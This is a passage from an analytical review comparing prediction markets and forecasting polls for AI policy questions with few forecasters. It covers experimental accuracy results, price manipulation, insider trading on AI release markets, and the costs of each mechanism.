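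In both seasons, the market's prices were more accurate than a simple mean of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. They did so most clearly early in questions that stayed open for a long time. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, puts the reduction in error at 10% to 20%.

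Some of that lead may come from conversation, since team members could discuss a question while traders mostly learned from prices. The formula also needed track records. Atanasov writes that the researchers could start giving more weight to skilled people once they had these for about twenty questions.

Many people took part in these questions. The 261 events match the combined total for the tournament's second and third seasons, and *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 80 traders per question in the third season's double auction. The experiment therefore shows that a good formula matters when dozens of people answer, but it can't show whether the same formula works for seven.

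### Asking traders what they believe

The polls and the market had different participants, who saw different information. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed both differences by polling the traders. In the tournament's third year, 535 people in a double auction had to state a probability each time they placed an order. The researchers compared market prices with these stated probabilities on 113 yes-or-no questions.

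The tournament's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. Halving the tournament's scores makes them comparable with the Metaculus scores given earlier.

| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Mean of the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, weighted and extremized | 0.210 |
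| Average of the price and the line above | 0.210 |

The final poll formula did slightly better than the price, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Averaging the formula's forecast with the price gave a clearer improvement over the price alone (p = 0.004) and did better on 85% of the questions, but its average score was no better than the formula's. The combination beat the price more consistently partly because half of it was the price, which kept the differences small.

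Averaging the price with the poll formula's forecast still improved accuracy, which shows that the traders' statements contained information their trades had not put into the price. The size of the improvement implies that the two forecasts typically differed by about 13 percentage points.

Dana and colleagues tested two explanations for the poll's early lead over the market. One was that some traders' views never reached the price because nobody accepted their offers, but adding those traders' beliefs to the poll didn't make it more accurate. The other was that traders may have avoided tying up money in distant questions, which would have left prices too close to 50%. But better calibration explained only a little of the poll's lead, which came mostly from being better at telling which events would happen.

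The formula's heavy use of track records may explain more. It gave each person a weight from 0.1 to 1 and raised that weight to the fourth power, so the most accurate person could count 10,000 times as much as the least accurate. A market also gives successful traders more influence as their wealth grows, but much more gradually. The published price was that of the day's last trade, which a person with a poor record could have made.

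The poll's advantage over prices was greatest far from resolution and when the bid-ask spread was wide, as thinly traded questions tend to be. In Dana and colleagues' regression, prices were more accurate than the poll formula just before a question resolved, provided the spread was close to zero. The two were equally accurate when about three months remained or when the spread reached about 21 percentage points. In the first half of a question's life, the poll scored 0.232 and the price 0.271 (lower is better), while in the second half the price was slightly ahead, with 0.185 against the poll's 0.191.

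An organiser with a new panel of five would struggle to copy the formula, because the most recent 20% of five forecasts is a single forecast. Weighting by past accuracy also moved the poll ahead of the market price, and a new panel has no accuracy record to use. Without that weighting the poll scored 0.249, worse than the market, although extremizing might have closed some of the gap. The poll also included only people who had chosen to trade on a question, which would have excluded some who had nothing to contribute.

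### Replacing the order book with a market maker

In the same season, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned another group to a logarithmic market maker. On the season's 147 questions, the market maker scored 0.211 and the double auction 0.245 (p = 0.024), though both attracted about the same number of traders and orders. Healy and colleagues' two-outcome results had pointed the other way, but they were inconclusive and came from a far smaller experiment.

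As theory predicts, the double auction tended to fall further behind on questions with fewer traders, but the correlation was only 0.17, so the number of traders accounted for about 3% of the variation in the gap. Traders also chose their own questions. The double auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, but that group includes many questions that were not thinly traded.

In Atanasov and colleagues' model, the market maker's lead fell from about 0.043 when a question opened to 0.009 when it closed. This timing fits the theory better, because order books are emptiest at the start.

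The researchers used the price of the last trade as the double auction's forecast, as Dana and colleagues did. That price can be out of date, so an organiser who published the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers might lose less accuracy than these comparisons suggest.

The market maker also had a weakness, which was that a trader who spent all $10,000 of their starting play money on one question could move the price only from 50% to about 66% with the chosen liquidity parameter, b. The following year, prices in a market of 122 top forecasters were too close to 50%. Extremizing them by multiplying their log-odds by 1.32, a figure the researchers had from earlier data, would have improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161. Lowering b might have had a similar effect. In Dana and colleagues' study, extremizing didn't improve the double auction's prices.

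### Better forecasters or a better mechanism?

The tournament's fourth season compared the market maker with team polls, and ordinary forecasters with people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. These are the scores on 136 questions:

| | About 400 ordinary forecasters | About 130 top forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls, simple mean | 0.228 | 0.166 |
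| Team polls, weighted and extremized | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Using top forecasters improved the score by about 0.045, far more than chance would explain. Using polls with the full formula instead of the market improved it by about 0.015, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A simple mean of the top forecasters' answers beat the most sophisticated formula applied to three times as many answers from ordinary forecasters. Many of the top forecasters chose which mechanism to use, and most of those who had already been in the elite polls stayed there, so the comparison between the two elite groups is less reliable than it would be with random assignment.

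Atanasov and colleagues then tested how few top forecasters were enough. They repeatedly picked two of the ten elite teams, 24 to 28 people in total, and averaged the members' forecasts. The average score was 0.176, compared with 0.166 for all ten teams and 0.228 for more than 300 ordinary forecasters. The typical top forecaster answered over 70% of the questions, so each combined forecast probably included about 20 people's predictions.

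That is the closest the tournament came to a question with few forecasters, and the small group was only slightly less accurate. But the researchers had selected these people from thousands, the teams discussed the questions, and the average member made more than five forecasts per question. Someone who needs a forecast about chip smuggling may know of only seven people who understand the subject and have no larger group to select from.

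Polls also rank ordinary forecasters more reliably than markets do, which helps an organiser who plans to run many questions. The correlation between people's rankings in one season and the next was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets, probably because one large bet can largely determine a trader's ranking for the season. However, people who reached the top 2% through the markets did just as well in the elite polls as those who reached it through polls, so a market can still identify the very best forecasters.

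Choosing people by their self-rated expertise seems to work less well. Atanasov reports in Scientific American that forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who rated themselves lower. Those forecasts were about geopolitics, so the finding may not carry over to AI. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* suggests, with only 40% confidence, that expertise could matter more in a technical field such as machine learning.

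That review also corrects a famous claim, which Berger repeats, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The 30% figure compares the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts, applied to a much wider group of forecasters, with an internal market where analysts traded. When the project's forecasters also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of their forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market, so at least part of the 30% came from the formula.

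### Scientists forecasting replications

Replication projects repeat published experiments to see whether the results hold up. Researchers have used markets and surveys to collect other scientists' forecasts of the outcomes. As with specialised AI questions, most people couldn't give a useful answer. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such forecasting studies, covering 103 findings, because each was too small to be very informative alone. Both the markets and the surveys were informative about which findings would replicate.

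These projects had more participants than one might expect. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, 162 people traded. Each hypothesis had at least 35 traders, and the average was 65.

A project on claims from COVID-19 preprints compared several ways of forecasting the same replications. The market opened at prices based on the original study's p-value, which measures how surprising its data would be if there were no real effect. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* gives the share of claims that each method put on the right side of 50%:

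| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Opening price, from p-values alone | 76% |
| Final market price | 69% |
| Mean of the survey answers | 72% |
| Mean of the five top-ranked people's survey answers | 76% |

Forecasts were 69% accurate with trading and 76% accurate without it. These percentages fit a sample of 29 claims, which would mean 20 correct with trading and 22 without. A difference of two claims is too small to show that trading made the forecasts worse, or to justify choosing one mechanism over the other. The more useful result is that a simple formula did about as well as the scientists, so an organiser should check whether such a formula exists before recruiting a panel.

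Among these projects, the market with the fewest traders was on experiments funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, the organisers wanted at least 50 participants and got enough sign-ups, but only 39 people traded. They bet on which of 22 hypotheses would receive strong support, and neither the market nor a survey of the participants predicted the results well. These were new experimental designs, so the scientists had less to go on than when they judged a published result, and changing the mechanism can't help when nobody has much information.

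Replication forecasts are also hard to score. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to say whether a finding replicated. If one verdict in ten were wrong at random, a forecasting method that is right 80% of the time would score 74%, and one that is right 70% of the time would score 66%. Faulty verdicts therefore make the difference between better and worse methods look smaller than it is.

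### Company markets

According to The Journal of Prediction Markets, more than a hundred companies had run internal prediction markets by 2009, some with only a handful of employees. Managers tend to tell their superiors the news that makes their projects look good, but an anonymous market lets the people doing the work say that a product will be late. An AI company could use one to forecast its own training runs and release dates.

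Company markets are less useful for comparing the accuracy of order books and market makers. A study of Google, Ford and a third company covered both, but Atanasov and colleagues note that the companies used the two on different questions.

Such markets can also fail to get information from the people who have it. They have struggled to predict the decisions of secretive committees because nobody who trades knows what the committee is thinking. A market among outsiders on whether a government will tighten chip export controls could have the same problem. Inside a company, a market can reveal the answer to too many people. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said the company stopped one project partly because the most valuable questions were so sensitive that anyone who saw the prices would become an insider under securities law. A poll avoids this because the organiser can collect forecasts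 without showing members the result.

### Prominent and obscure questions on the same exchange

A market that forecasts its main question well can still forecast its minor ones badly. In the last month of the 2024 US presidential race, all the markets studied in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* beat the statistical models based on opinion polls. On a 0-to-1 scale where lower is better, Kalshi scored 0.185 and the models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Because these scores cover a single election result, they mostly reflect which forecasters leaned towards the winner.

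For individual seats in the House of Representatives, however, the model from the website FiveThirtyEight was more accurate than Kalshi. Over six days, the model scored 0.192 across 24 districts and Kalshi scored 0.241. Kalshi did better in only four of the districts. Although Kalshi is a real-money exchange that drew heavy trading on the presidency, its forecasts for these smaller contests were barely better than saying 50% every time. One surprise can affect many districts at once, so this is weaker evidence than 24 unrelated questions would be.

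Even busy markets may have only a small advantage over simpler methods. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010) found that betting markets were only slightly more accurate than opinion polls across thousands of American football games. Very simple statistical models were nearly as accurate as both. However, football fans see the betting odds before they answer a poll, so their answers may partly reflect those odds.

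### A bias that outsiders don't correct

Some Manifold users open markets on their own lives, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 of these markets, which had a median of nine traders besides the person concerned. They compared these with 6,272 markets on outside events such as elections and technology releases, where the median was 12.

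The final prices of the personal markets averaged 49.4%, and 45.0% of those markets resolved "yes". When the final price was between 20% and 80%, the gap was 9.4 percentage points. Prices in the markets on outside events were too high by only 0.9 points on average. The personal markets also had a worse Brier score (0.105) than the markets on outside events (0.049), on the 0-to-1 scale.

Nearly all the markets opened at 50%, and the difference came from how people traded. On the first day, traders lowered prices on outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events happen. They lowered prices on people's goals by only 0.8 points, but lowered prices on outcomes those people wouldn't want, such as falling ill, by 6.4 points.

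Trades by the one person who knew how the thesis was going accounted for 38% of the price's total movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for trades by the creators of markets on outside events. Nearly half of that person's contribution came on the last day, too late to be of much use for planning.

Recalibrating the prices also helped little: a correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%. The main problem was that prices didn't distinguish well between the people who would succeed and those who would fail, and lowering every price by a few points doesn't fix that.

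A market on whether an AI company will meet its own release date may have the same problem. Outsiders know the announced plan, while the staff know whether the work is on schedule and often aren't allowed to trade. But the markets on outside events were nearly as thin as the personal ones and close to calibrated even a week before they closed. So having only a dozen traders doesn't by itself bias a market. The bias seems to arise when almost all the relevant knowledge belongs to someone who trades late or not at all.

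### The missing test on AI questions

None of these projects compared mechanisms specifically on AI questions with few forecasters. The randomised experiments were about geopolitics and had dozens of people on a typical question. The smaller markets either had no poll to compare with or had too few outcomes to tell whether the market or the poll was more accurate.

Such a test would take an AI policy panel at least 24 years if ten of its questions resolved each year. In the tournament's fourth season, polls led the market maker by 0.015 after 136 questions. If that lead is real, it would reach twice its standard error after about 240 questions of the same kind.

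## How easily can one person distort the result?

The studies so far mostly involved people who wanted to forecast well, but some people care more about which number gets published. Suppose Hugo sells compliance software and wants his customers to think a new AI export rule is likely. In a group of five or ten, he is a large share of the participants.

### Why a manipulator might help

Suppose the rule really has a 50% chance, and a logarithmic market maker with b = 100 is quoting 50%. Hugo spends $91.6 on "yes" shares, which moves the price to 80%. His expected loss is $22.3, and anyone who knows that 50% is right can expect to make $22.3 by moving the price back to 50%.

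Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make prices more accurate. They adapt a model by Albert Kyle in which an informed trader profits at the expense of noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the answer. In Kyle's model, extra noise leaves the price just as accurate because the informed trader responds by betting more. Hanson and Oprea add that larger profits give people a reason to do more research, which can make the price more accurate.

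In their model, a manipulator's average aim has no effect. If traders expect Hugo to push the price up by 30 points, they allow for it. Only the part of his aim that they can't predict moves the price, and that part creates profits for informed traders.

The argument holds only if informed people are present, funded and aware. Someone must already know that 50% is right, or be able to find out for less than $22.30 worth of time. That person also needs $47 to move the price back, and has a 50% chance of losing it. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004) assumes that traders are indifferent to such risks.

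The hardest condition to meet may be that traders know someone is trying to manipulate the price. In *Rah Price Manipulators* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects accuracy to improve when powerful interests "are known to want to manipulate" a market that nearly anyone can join. Traders who don't know about Hugo may mistake him for an insider. Suppose Chloe thinks there is a 60% chance that the buyer is an official who knows the rule is coming. Her estimate becomes 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, so she leaves the price where it is.

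### Laboratory tests with different results

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested manipulation in 2006 with an asset that could be worth one of three amounts. Half the traders privately learned one of the two wrong amounts and half learned the other, so together they knew the asset's value. In some markets, some of the traders received a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

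In Oprea, Porter and colleagues' *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, observers who couldn't trade made forecasts from the prices, and some traders could earn a bonus by steering those forecasts towards a target. These traders tried, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave the manipulator much larger advantages. Eight ordinary traders traded in a double auction, each with 300 units of laboratory money and a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. The manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the money, and knew the answer. The researchers paid manipulators only for misleading the observers, so trading losses didn't reduce the manipulators' pay.

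Without manipulators, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the forecast implied by all eight clues, or 0.59 in a version where traders had more money. In the version with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Observers with no earlier experience did worse than guessing because their forecasts tended to point away from the true answer.

The manipulators made a trading profit in nearly 70% of the periods in which they were active, and the ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average. These results are a problem for Hanson and Oprea's argument, which relies on informed traders profiting from the manipulator. But these manipulators knew the answer, which probably helped them trade profitably, whereas Hugo doesn't know whether the government will adopt the export rule.

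The order book still contained some information. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers, and the number of bids minus the number of asks helped to predict the answer. The most successful observers used this difference. An organiser could do the same, although a manipulator who knew this could also post misleading offers.

Deck and colleagues tested only one group of eight inexperienced traders against manipulators, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The traders knew that a manipulator might be active, but each had only one weak clue and much less money than the manipulators. These conditions are closer to those of a specialised AI question than to those of a market where several people know enough to correct the price.

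### Moving 817 prices at random

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi tested manipulation in 817 real yes-or-no markets on Manifold, including 103 on AI, the largest topic. In each market, they chose at random whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points with a single bet, lower it by 5 with a single bet, or do nothing. Because the choice was random, any lasting price difference between the groups must come from the bets or from luck.

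| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered prices |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

All the later gaps were too large to be plausibly due to chance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had concluded in 2004 that manipulation had little effect on prices beyond the short term. But much of the earlier evidence came from prominent elections and horse races, where many people watch the price.

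The bets were also cheap, because the researchers left out any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money, worth about $2 at the time.

How much of the gap disappeared in a week depended on the kind of market:

| Markets | Share of the gap gone after a week |
|---|---|
| All | 25% |
| Below the median number of traders | 17% |
| At or above the median number of traders | 33% |
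| Top quarter by number of traders (56 on average) | 37% |
| No matching Metaculus question | 23% |
| Matching Metaculus question | 47% |
| No trading in the previous day | 19% |
| Some trading in the previous day | 51% |

The difference between markets with and without recent trading was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The evidence was weaker for the number of traders (p = 0.06) and for Metaculus questions (p = 0.10). The researchers didn't assign these features at random, so Metaculus forecasts may not have caused those markets to recover faster. They are a plausible cause, though, because traders with an outside estimate have less reason to treat a price change as new information.

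Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations support both explanations. With 11 traders who ignored the price when forming their beliefs, 40% of a 5-point push eventually disappeared. With 61 such traders, who had more money in total, 82% of it disappeared. When the 11 traders instead moved their beliefs 80% of the way towards the price, only 16% of the push disappeared.

The experiment on Manifold excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, and the average market had 27. The main results therefore don't cover the AI questions with the fewest traders. If the pattern continues, one person's push on the price would last even longer in those markets.

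A smaller follow-up used 110 markets where traders could win real money. The markets averaged 14 traders, and some had only one. Rasooly and Rozzi moved these prices by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16. The gap of 8 points fell to 4.6 in six days. Real money therefore didn't prevent manipulation, though prices may have recovered somewhat faster.

A 5-point push does little damage by itself. If the original price was right, it raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0025, but a 30-point push raises it by 0.09. Rasooly and Rozzi note that a determined manipulator could bet repeatedly. They didn't test whether larger pushes last as long, and they suspect other traders would find very large ones less believable.

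### What one false forecast can do

Suppose Hugo joins a poll instead. The other four members say 50%. Hugo also believes 50% but says 99%. The organiser pays each person $100 × (1 − Brier score).

| Method | Published forecast | Hugo's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic market maker, b = 100 | 80%, until someone trades | $22.3 |
| Median | 50% | $24.0 |
| Mean | 59.8% | $24.0 |
| Average in log-odds | 71.5% | $24.0 |
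| Log-odds × 1.5 | 79.9% | $24.0 |

The losses are similar only because of the amounts chosen, since the cost of moving the market maker's price rises in proportion to b. In an unpaid poll, he loses no money by lying and risks only his reputation.

Hugo moves the extremized forecast about three times as far as he moves the mean, and he can raise it to 88.8% by forecasting 99.9%. This is another reason to cap individual forecasts.

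The median gives less protection when honest people disagree. Suppose the honest forecasts are 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 90%, and the person who would have said 60% says 99% instead. The median rises from 70% to 75%, and the mean rises from 72% to 79.8%. If three of the five forecasters conspire, they can set the median wherever they like.

Lying is especially cheap in a shared-payoff poll, because Hugo pays only for the error in the group's average. If everyone receives $400 × (1 − Brier score of the average), his false 99% costs him and every other member $3.84 each. The others could bring the average back to 50% by each saying about 38% in the next round, but they would have to be confident that Hugo was lying, and he could wait until the last round to lie.

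In a double auction, the cost of distorting the price depends on which offers are open. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have each offered to sell ten contracts, at 55, 50 and 42 cents. Hugo can buy all thirty for $14.70. If the right probability is 39%, the contracts are worth $11.70, so he expects to lose $3. He then bids 80 cents for one more contract. If the others are away, a data feed that treats a missing ask as $1 will show a midpoint of 90%. If they are watching, one of them will sell to him immediately.

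Traders in a prediction market can make money by correcting a distorted price, whereas an ordinary poll relies on its organiser and the formula that combines the forecasts. When only a few people take part, the organiser may be a better safeguard than traders. An organiser who sees four forecasts of 50% and one of 99% can ask for an explanation the same day, but it may take weeks for a trader to notice a distorted price.

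### Insider trading on AI releases

Manipulators move the forecast towards the number they want, while insiders who trade for profit usually move it towards the truth, because that is how they make money. For example, an employee who knows that a model will come out on Thursday can make a poor forecast nearly perfect.

Several bets on AI releases have looked suspicious. In 2025, the owners of 13 wallets with no previous activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's ChatGPT browser, according to Gizmodo, which cites the data firm Unusual Whales. They had opened all the wallets within 40 hours of the announcement. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that the users of four Polymarket accounts made over $13,000 between them that December by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the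 11th.

In November 2025, a wallet known as AlphaRaccoon reportedly made more than $150,000 betting on the launch window for Google's Gemini 3.0 (Dubach, *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that the account belonged to a Google engineer who now faces insider-trading charges. However, the bets from the complaint that Fortune (2026) describes were on Google's search rankings, not its AI releases. The engineer asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

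OpenAI hasn't revealed which bets led it to fire an employee. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events since March 2023, based on signs such as account age and bet size. These signs are grounds for suspicion but don't prove insider trading, since a lucky outsider with a new account would look much the same.

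The gain in accuracy from such trades may come too late to be useful. A customer planning next quarter's budget gains little from learning a launch date 40 hours early. Meanwhile, the possibility of insiders discourages others from trading for as long as the market is open. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) also notes that known cases on Polymarket weren't concentrated in the largest markets, so markets with little trading can have insiders too.

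How much an insider harms other participants depends on the mechanism. In a double auction, an insider's profit is another trader's loss. With a logarithmic market maker, the sponsor funds the insider's profit, but an insider who trades first still leaves little for a researcher to earn. In a poll that pays people for their own scores, an insider's forecast takes nothing from anyone else, so an organiser who wants to use inside knowledge lawfully would do best with this kind of poll.

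Under US law, trading on private information in these markets is generally unlawful only if someone deceptively obtains or uses the information in breach of a duty to its source, as Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*. An outsider who trades after working out METR's next result from public data probably hasn't broken the law, but an employee who trades on the unpublished figure may have. Exchanges can set stricter rules than the law does.

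### Forecasters who can change the answer

Some people can influence the event itself. A manager who decides when to release a model can bet on a delay and then cause one. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* says contracts are particularly open to manipulation when one or a few people control the event. Many AI questions are about such events, including those on release dates, a company's safety policies and when METR publishes a result.

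A small subsidy limits how much someone can earn by changing the outcome. Suppose a logarithmic market maker with b = 100 prices "yes" on a release before July at 80%. A manager who controls the release date can buy "no" until the price of "yes" falls to 1%, then delay the release and make 100 ln(0.99/0.2), or about $160. Few managers would delay a product for that. With b = 10,000, the same strategy would make about $16,000. So a larger subsidy makes it more expensive to distort the forecast but more profitable to change the outcome.

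It may be easier to influence the measurement that resolves a question. Struct lists a Polymarket contract with 536 traders. It paid out only if a Google model led Chatbot Arena at noon on 31 January 2026 and Gemini 3 scored at least 40% on two benchmarks. Traders could try to affect the leaderboard by voting, and Google could affect it by choosing when to submit a model.

The person who resolves the question has the most direct influence on the result. On Manifold, users create and resolve most markets. An organiser can avoid a conflict of interest by choosing a resolver who neither forecasts nor trades on the question, and by writing down in advance how to settle borderline cases.

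### Safeguards for a small group

Identity checks stop one person from posing as several. Suppose five honest people forecast 50% in an open poll, and Hugo uses fake accounts to submit forecasts of 99%. Four fake accounts raise the mean to 71.8% but leave the median at 50%, and a fifth raises the median to 74.5%. An organiser who personally invites five specialists is already protected against fake accounts.

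Checking where people work is more likely to remove useful forecasters. In June 2026, Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify their employment, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. That may reassure other traders, but on some AI questions almost every well-informed person works for a company with a stake in the answer. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that some firms ban staff from any bet connected with the company, while OpenAI's rule covers only bets based on inside knowledge. The narrower rule lets employees use their general expertise but is harder to enforce.

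A position limit caps how far one person can move a price. If b is 100 and nobody can spend more than $50, Hugo can raise the price from 50% only to 69.7%. Another trader can undo that for about $33, which is within the limit. But the limit also stops an expert who knows the answer from moving the price further, and it doesn't stop Hugo if he can open 13 wallets.

Publishing a median or an average of recent prices helps only if other traders correct the distortion quickly. A weekly average would hide most of a distortion that lasted an hour, but many of those Rasooly and Rozzi caused lasted for weeks. Publishing a separate poll beside the market looks more promising, because prices recovered much faster when Metaculus had the same question. An organiser with seven specialists might have to ask the same people for both, so the poll should at least collect their forecasts before they see the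 market price.

Track records discourage people from lying often, but they don't discourage someone from lying once, on the question that matters most. If Hugo forecasts honestly on 49 questions and says 99% on one where he believes 50%, he should expect his average Brier score to worsen by only about 0.005. If the organiser gives more weight to people with good records, Hugo's lie will also distort the result more.

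Asking forecasters to disclose their interests takes little effort and suits small panels. Disclosure won't reveal everything, and someone with an interest may still be the best forecaster in the group. But it shows the likely direction of any bias, and knowing that direction allowed traders in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's experiment to correct for it. The organiser can then publish the forecast with and without the people who have a stake. In Hugo's poll, the mean would be 59.8% with him and 50% without him, and readers would know to ask what he based his 99% on.

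## What does each mechanism cost?

Collecting forecasts takes money to pay participants and to cover any trading losses the sponsor absorbs. It also takes participants' time and the work of writing and resolving questions. Who provides the money, time and work depends on the mechanism.

| | Payments to participants | Trading losses | Participants' time | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | Optional rewards for posting offers | Less accurate traders | Traders, who recover it only if they profit | Exchange or organiser |
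| Logarithmic market maker | Optional starting balances | Sponsor, up to b ln 2 per yes-or-no question, and less accurate traders | Traders, who can recover it from the sponsor's losses | Organiser |
| Scoring-rule poll | Fees or prizes from the sponsor | None | Sponsor, or volunteers | Organiser |

Extremizing costs nothing if the organiser uses a multiplier from earlier research. Estimating one from a panel's own record would cost $43,200 if it took 90 resolved questions and eight people were each paid $60 per answer.

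### Why a free market may reveal little

A double auction can cost its sponsor nothing because the losing traders pay the winners, but on an obscure question traders may find hardly anyone to win money from.

Suppose an expert spends three hours working out that an event priced at 50% is 80% likely, and other traders are offering 50 contracts at 50 cents each. Buying them all earns her an expected $15, or $5 an hour before fees. To earn $100 an hour, she would need 1,000 contracts at that price.

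In *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, Hanson argues that sponsors should pay for the information they want. He was answering Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, who argued that markets fail when a question is dull or when people fear insiders, because too few noise traders turn up. Hanson replies that noise traders are just a free subsidy, and that if a sponsor provides one instead, a market can work even when every trader is there only for profit. He calls this an information prize, since the sponsor doesn't pay if nobody finds anything.

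The two sides also disagreed about markets that had wrongly predicted the discovery of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Snowberg and his co-authors said these markets had no information to combine. Hanson says the information existed, but the markets offered traders too little money to reveal it. He accepts that some information costs more than anyone will pay. A reader commented under his post that a market with too small a subsidy can seem to work well while predicting badly, and that the right subsidy is hard to know beforehand.

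### Twenty questions for $10,000

Suppose a sponsor has $10,000 for participants, 20 yes-or-no AI questions and eight informed people. The forecast on each question starts at 50%, and an hour's research would justify moving it to either 80% or 20%. The $10,000 doesn't cover writing and resolving the questions.

If every market maker loses its maximum, the budget allows $500 per question, so b = 500/ln 2 = 721. Someone who rightly moves one question from 50% to 80% can expect to make:

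721 × [0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5)] = $139

In a poll, eight people answering 20 questions make 160 forecasts, so the same budget comes to $62.50 per forecast. If each forecast takes an hour, that is $62.50 an hour.

The market maker's $139 goes only to whoever trades first. If all eight people research the same question and reach the same answer, they earn an average of $17 an hour. They would earn more by dividing up the questions. That is efficient for the sponsor, but it loses the benefit of averaging independent judgements.

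Traders also need money to stake. Moving the probability on one question to 80% takes $661, and doing the same for all 20 takes about $13,200, or $1,650 per person. If the sponsor gives each person $600 to trade with and keep, $5,200 of the budget is left to cover trading losses. That lowers b to 375 and the expected reward to $72.

However, the sponsor will probably spend less than $10,000 on the market maker. If traders move the price of every question to a well-calibrated 80% or 20% and trading then closes, the expected loss is about $2,780. If trading stays open until everyone knows the answers, the sponsor loses the full $500 on each question. An average of $361 of that goes to whoever reacts fastest to the news, more than twice what the researcher earns. Closing trading before the news arrives is easy for a question about a scheduled test result, but harder for one about whether something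 will happen by December.

A poll has the opposite problem, because most of the money pays people for taking part. If the organiser pays $62.50 × (1 − Brier score) per forecast, someone who says 50% without research gets $46.88, and an hour's research adds an expected $5.62. That is far less than the market maker's $139, so a poll depends more on choosing people who will do the research anyway.

Keeping a poll current also costs more. If the panel updates its forecasts every month for a year, the budget covers only $5.20 per forecast, enough for five minutes at the original hourly rate. A market maker can stay open all year without increasing its maximum loss, though its price updates only when someone trades.

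### What forecasting panels pay

The poll's $62.50 per forecast is more than some established panels pay. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP offers experts $2,000 a year for 12 surveys of five or six questions each, or $167 per survey. At the median of 44 minutes per survey, that is about $227 an hour. The true hourly rate is lower because the timer stops when people leave the page to look something up.

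*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people, paid 39 superforecasters $1,000 each plus bonuses. Each had nine days to answer 20 assigned questions and could answer others. The 200 questions averaged about eight forecasts each, so each question cost about $195 before bonuses. At that price, a sponsor could get forecasts on all 20 AI questions for $3,900, but they would come from skilled generalists who may know little about AI policy.

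Academic panels can be cheaper still. The Social Science Prediction Platform pays panel members $200 to forecast research results for six months, completing surveys for roughly 15 to 25 projects, according to its page *About the Forecasting Panel*.

| Panel | Approximate pay per person |
|---|---|
| LEAP experts | $28 to $33 per question |
| *ForecastBench* superforecasters | $50 per assigned question, plus bonuses |
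| Social Science Prediction Platform | $8 to $13 per project |

Published fees leave out recruitment and staff. Alexander puts the price of hiring a team of superforecasters at thousands of dollars and several weeks.

Tournaments pay forecasters according to their results. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a $50,000 prize pool for AI forecasters on 297 scored questions in 2026, or $168 per question. Metaculus had its team of ten professional human forecasters answer only 99 of them. Contests for people can also lead to jobs. Metaculus' *Bridgewater Contest* had $30,000 in prizes, and the investment firm Bridgewater made several job offers after the previous contest.

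The cost of running company markets is harder to find. Hanson says firms "pay lots" to create the markets, fund employees' accounts and subsidise market makers, but gives no figures. The working hours employees spend on the markets may well cost more than the subsidy.

### Two hundred questions, or linked questions

With 200 questions, the $10,000 budget allows $50 per question. The market maker's b falls to 72, and the expected reward for the same correction falls to $13.90. If all eight people are polled, each can be paid $6.25 per forecast.

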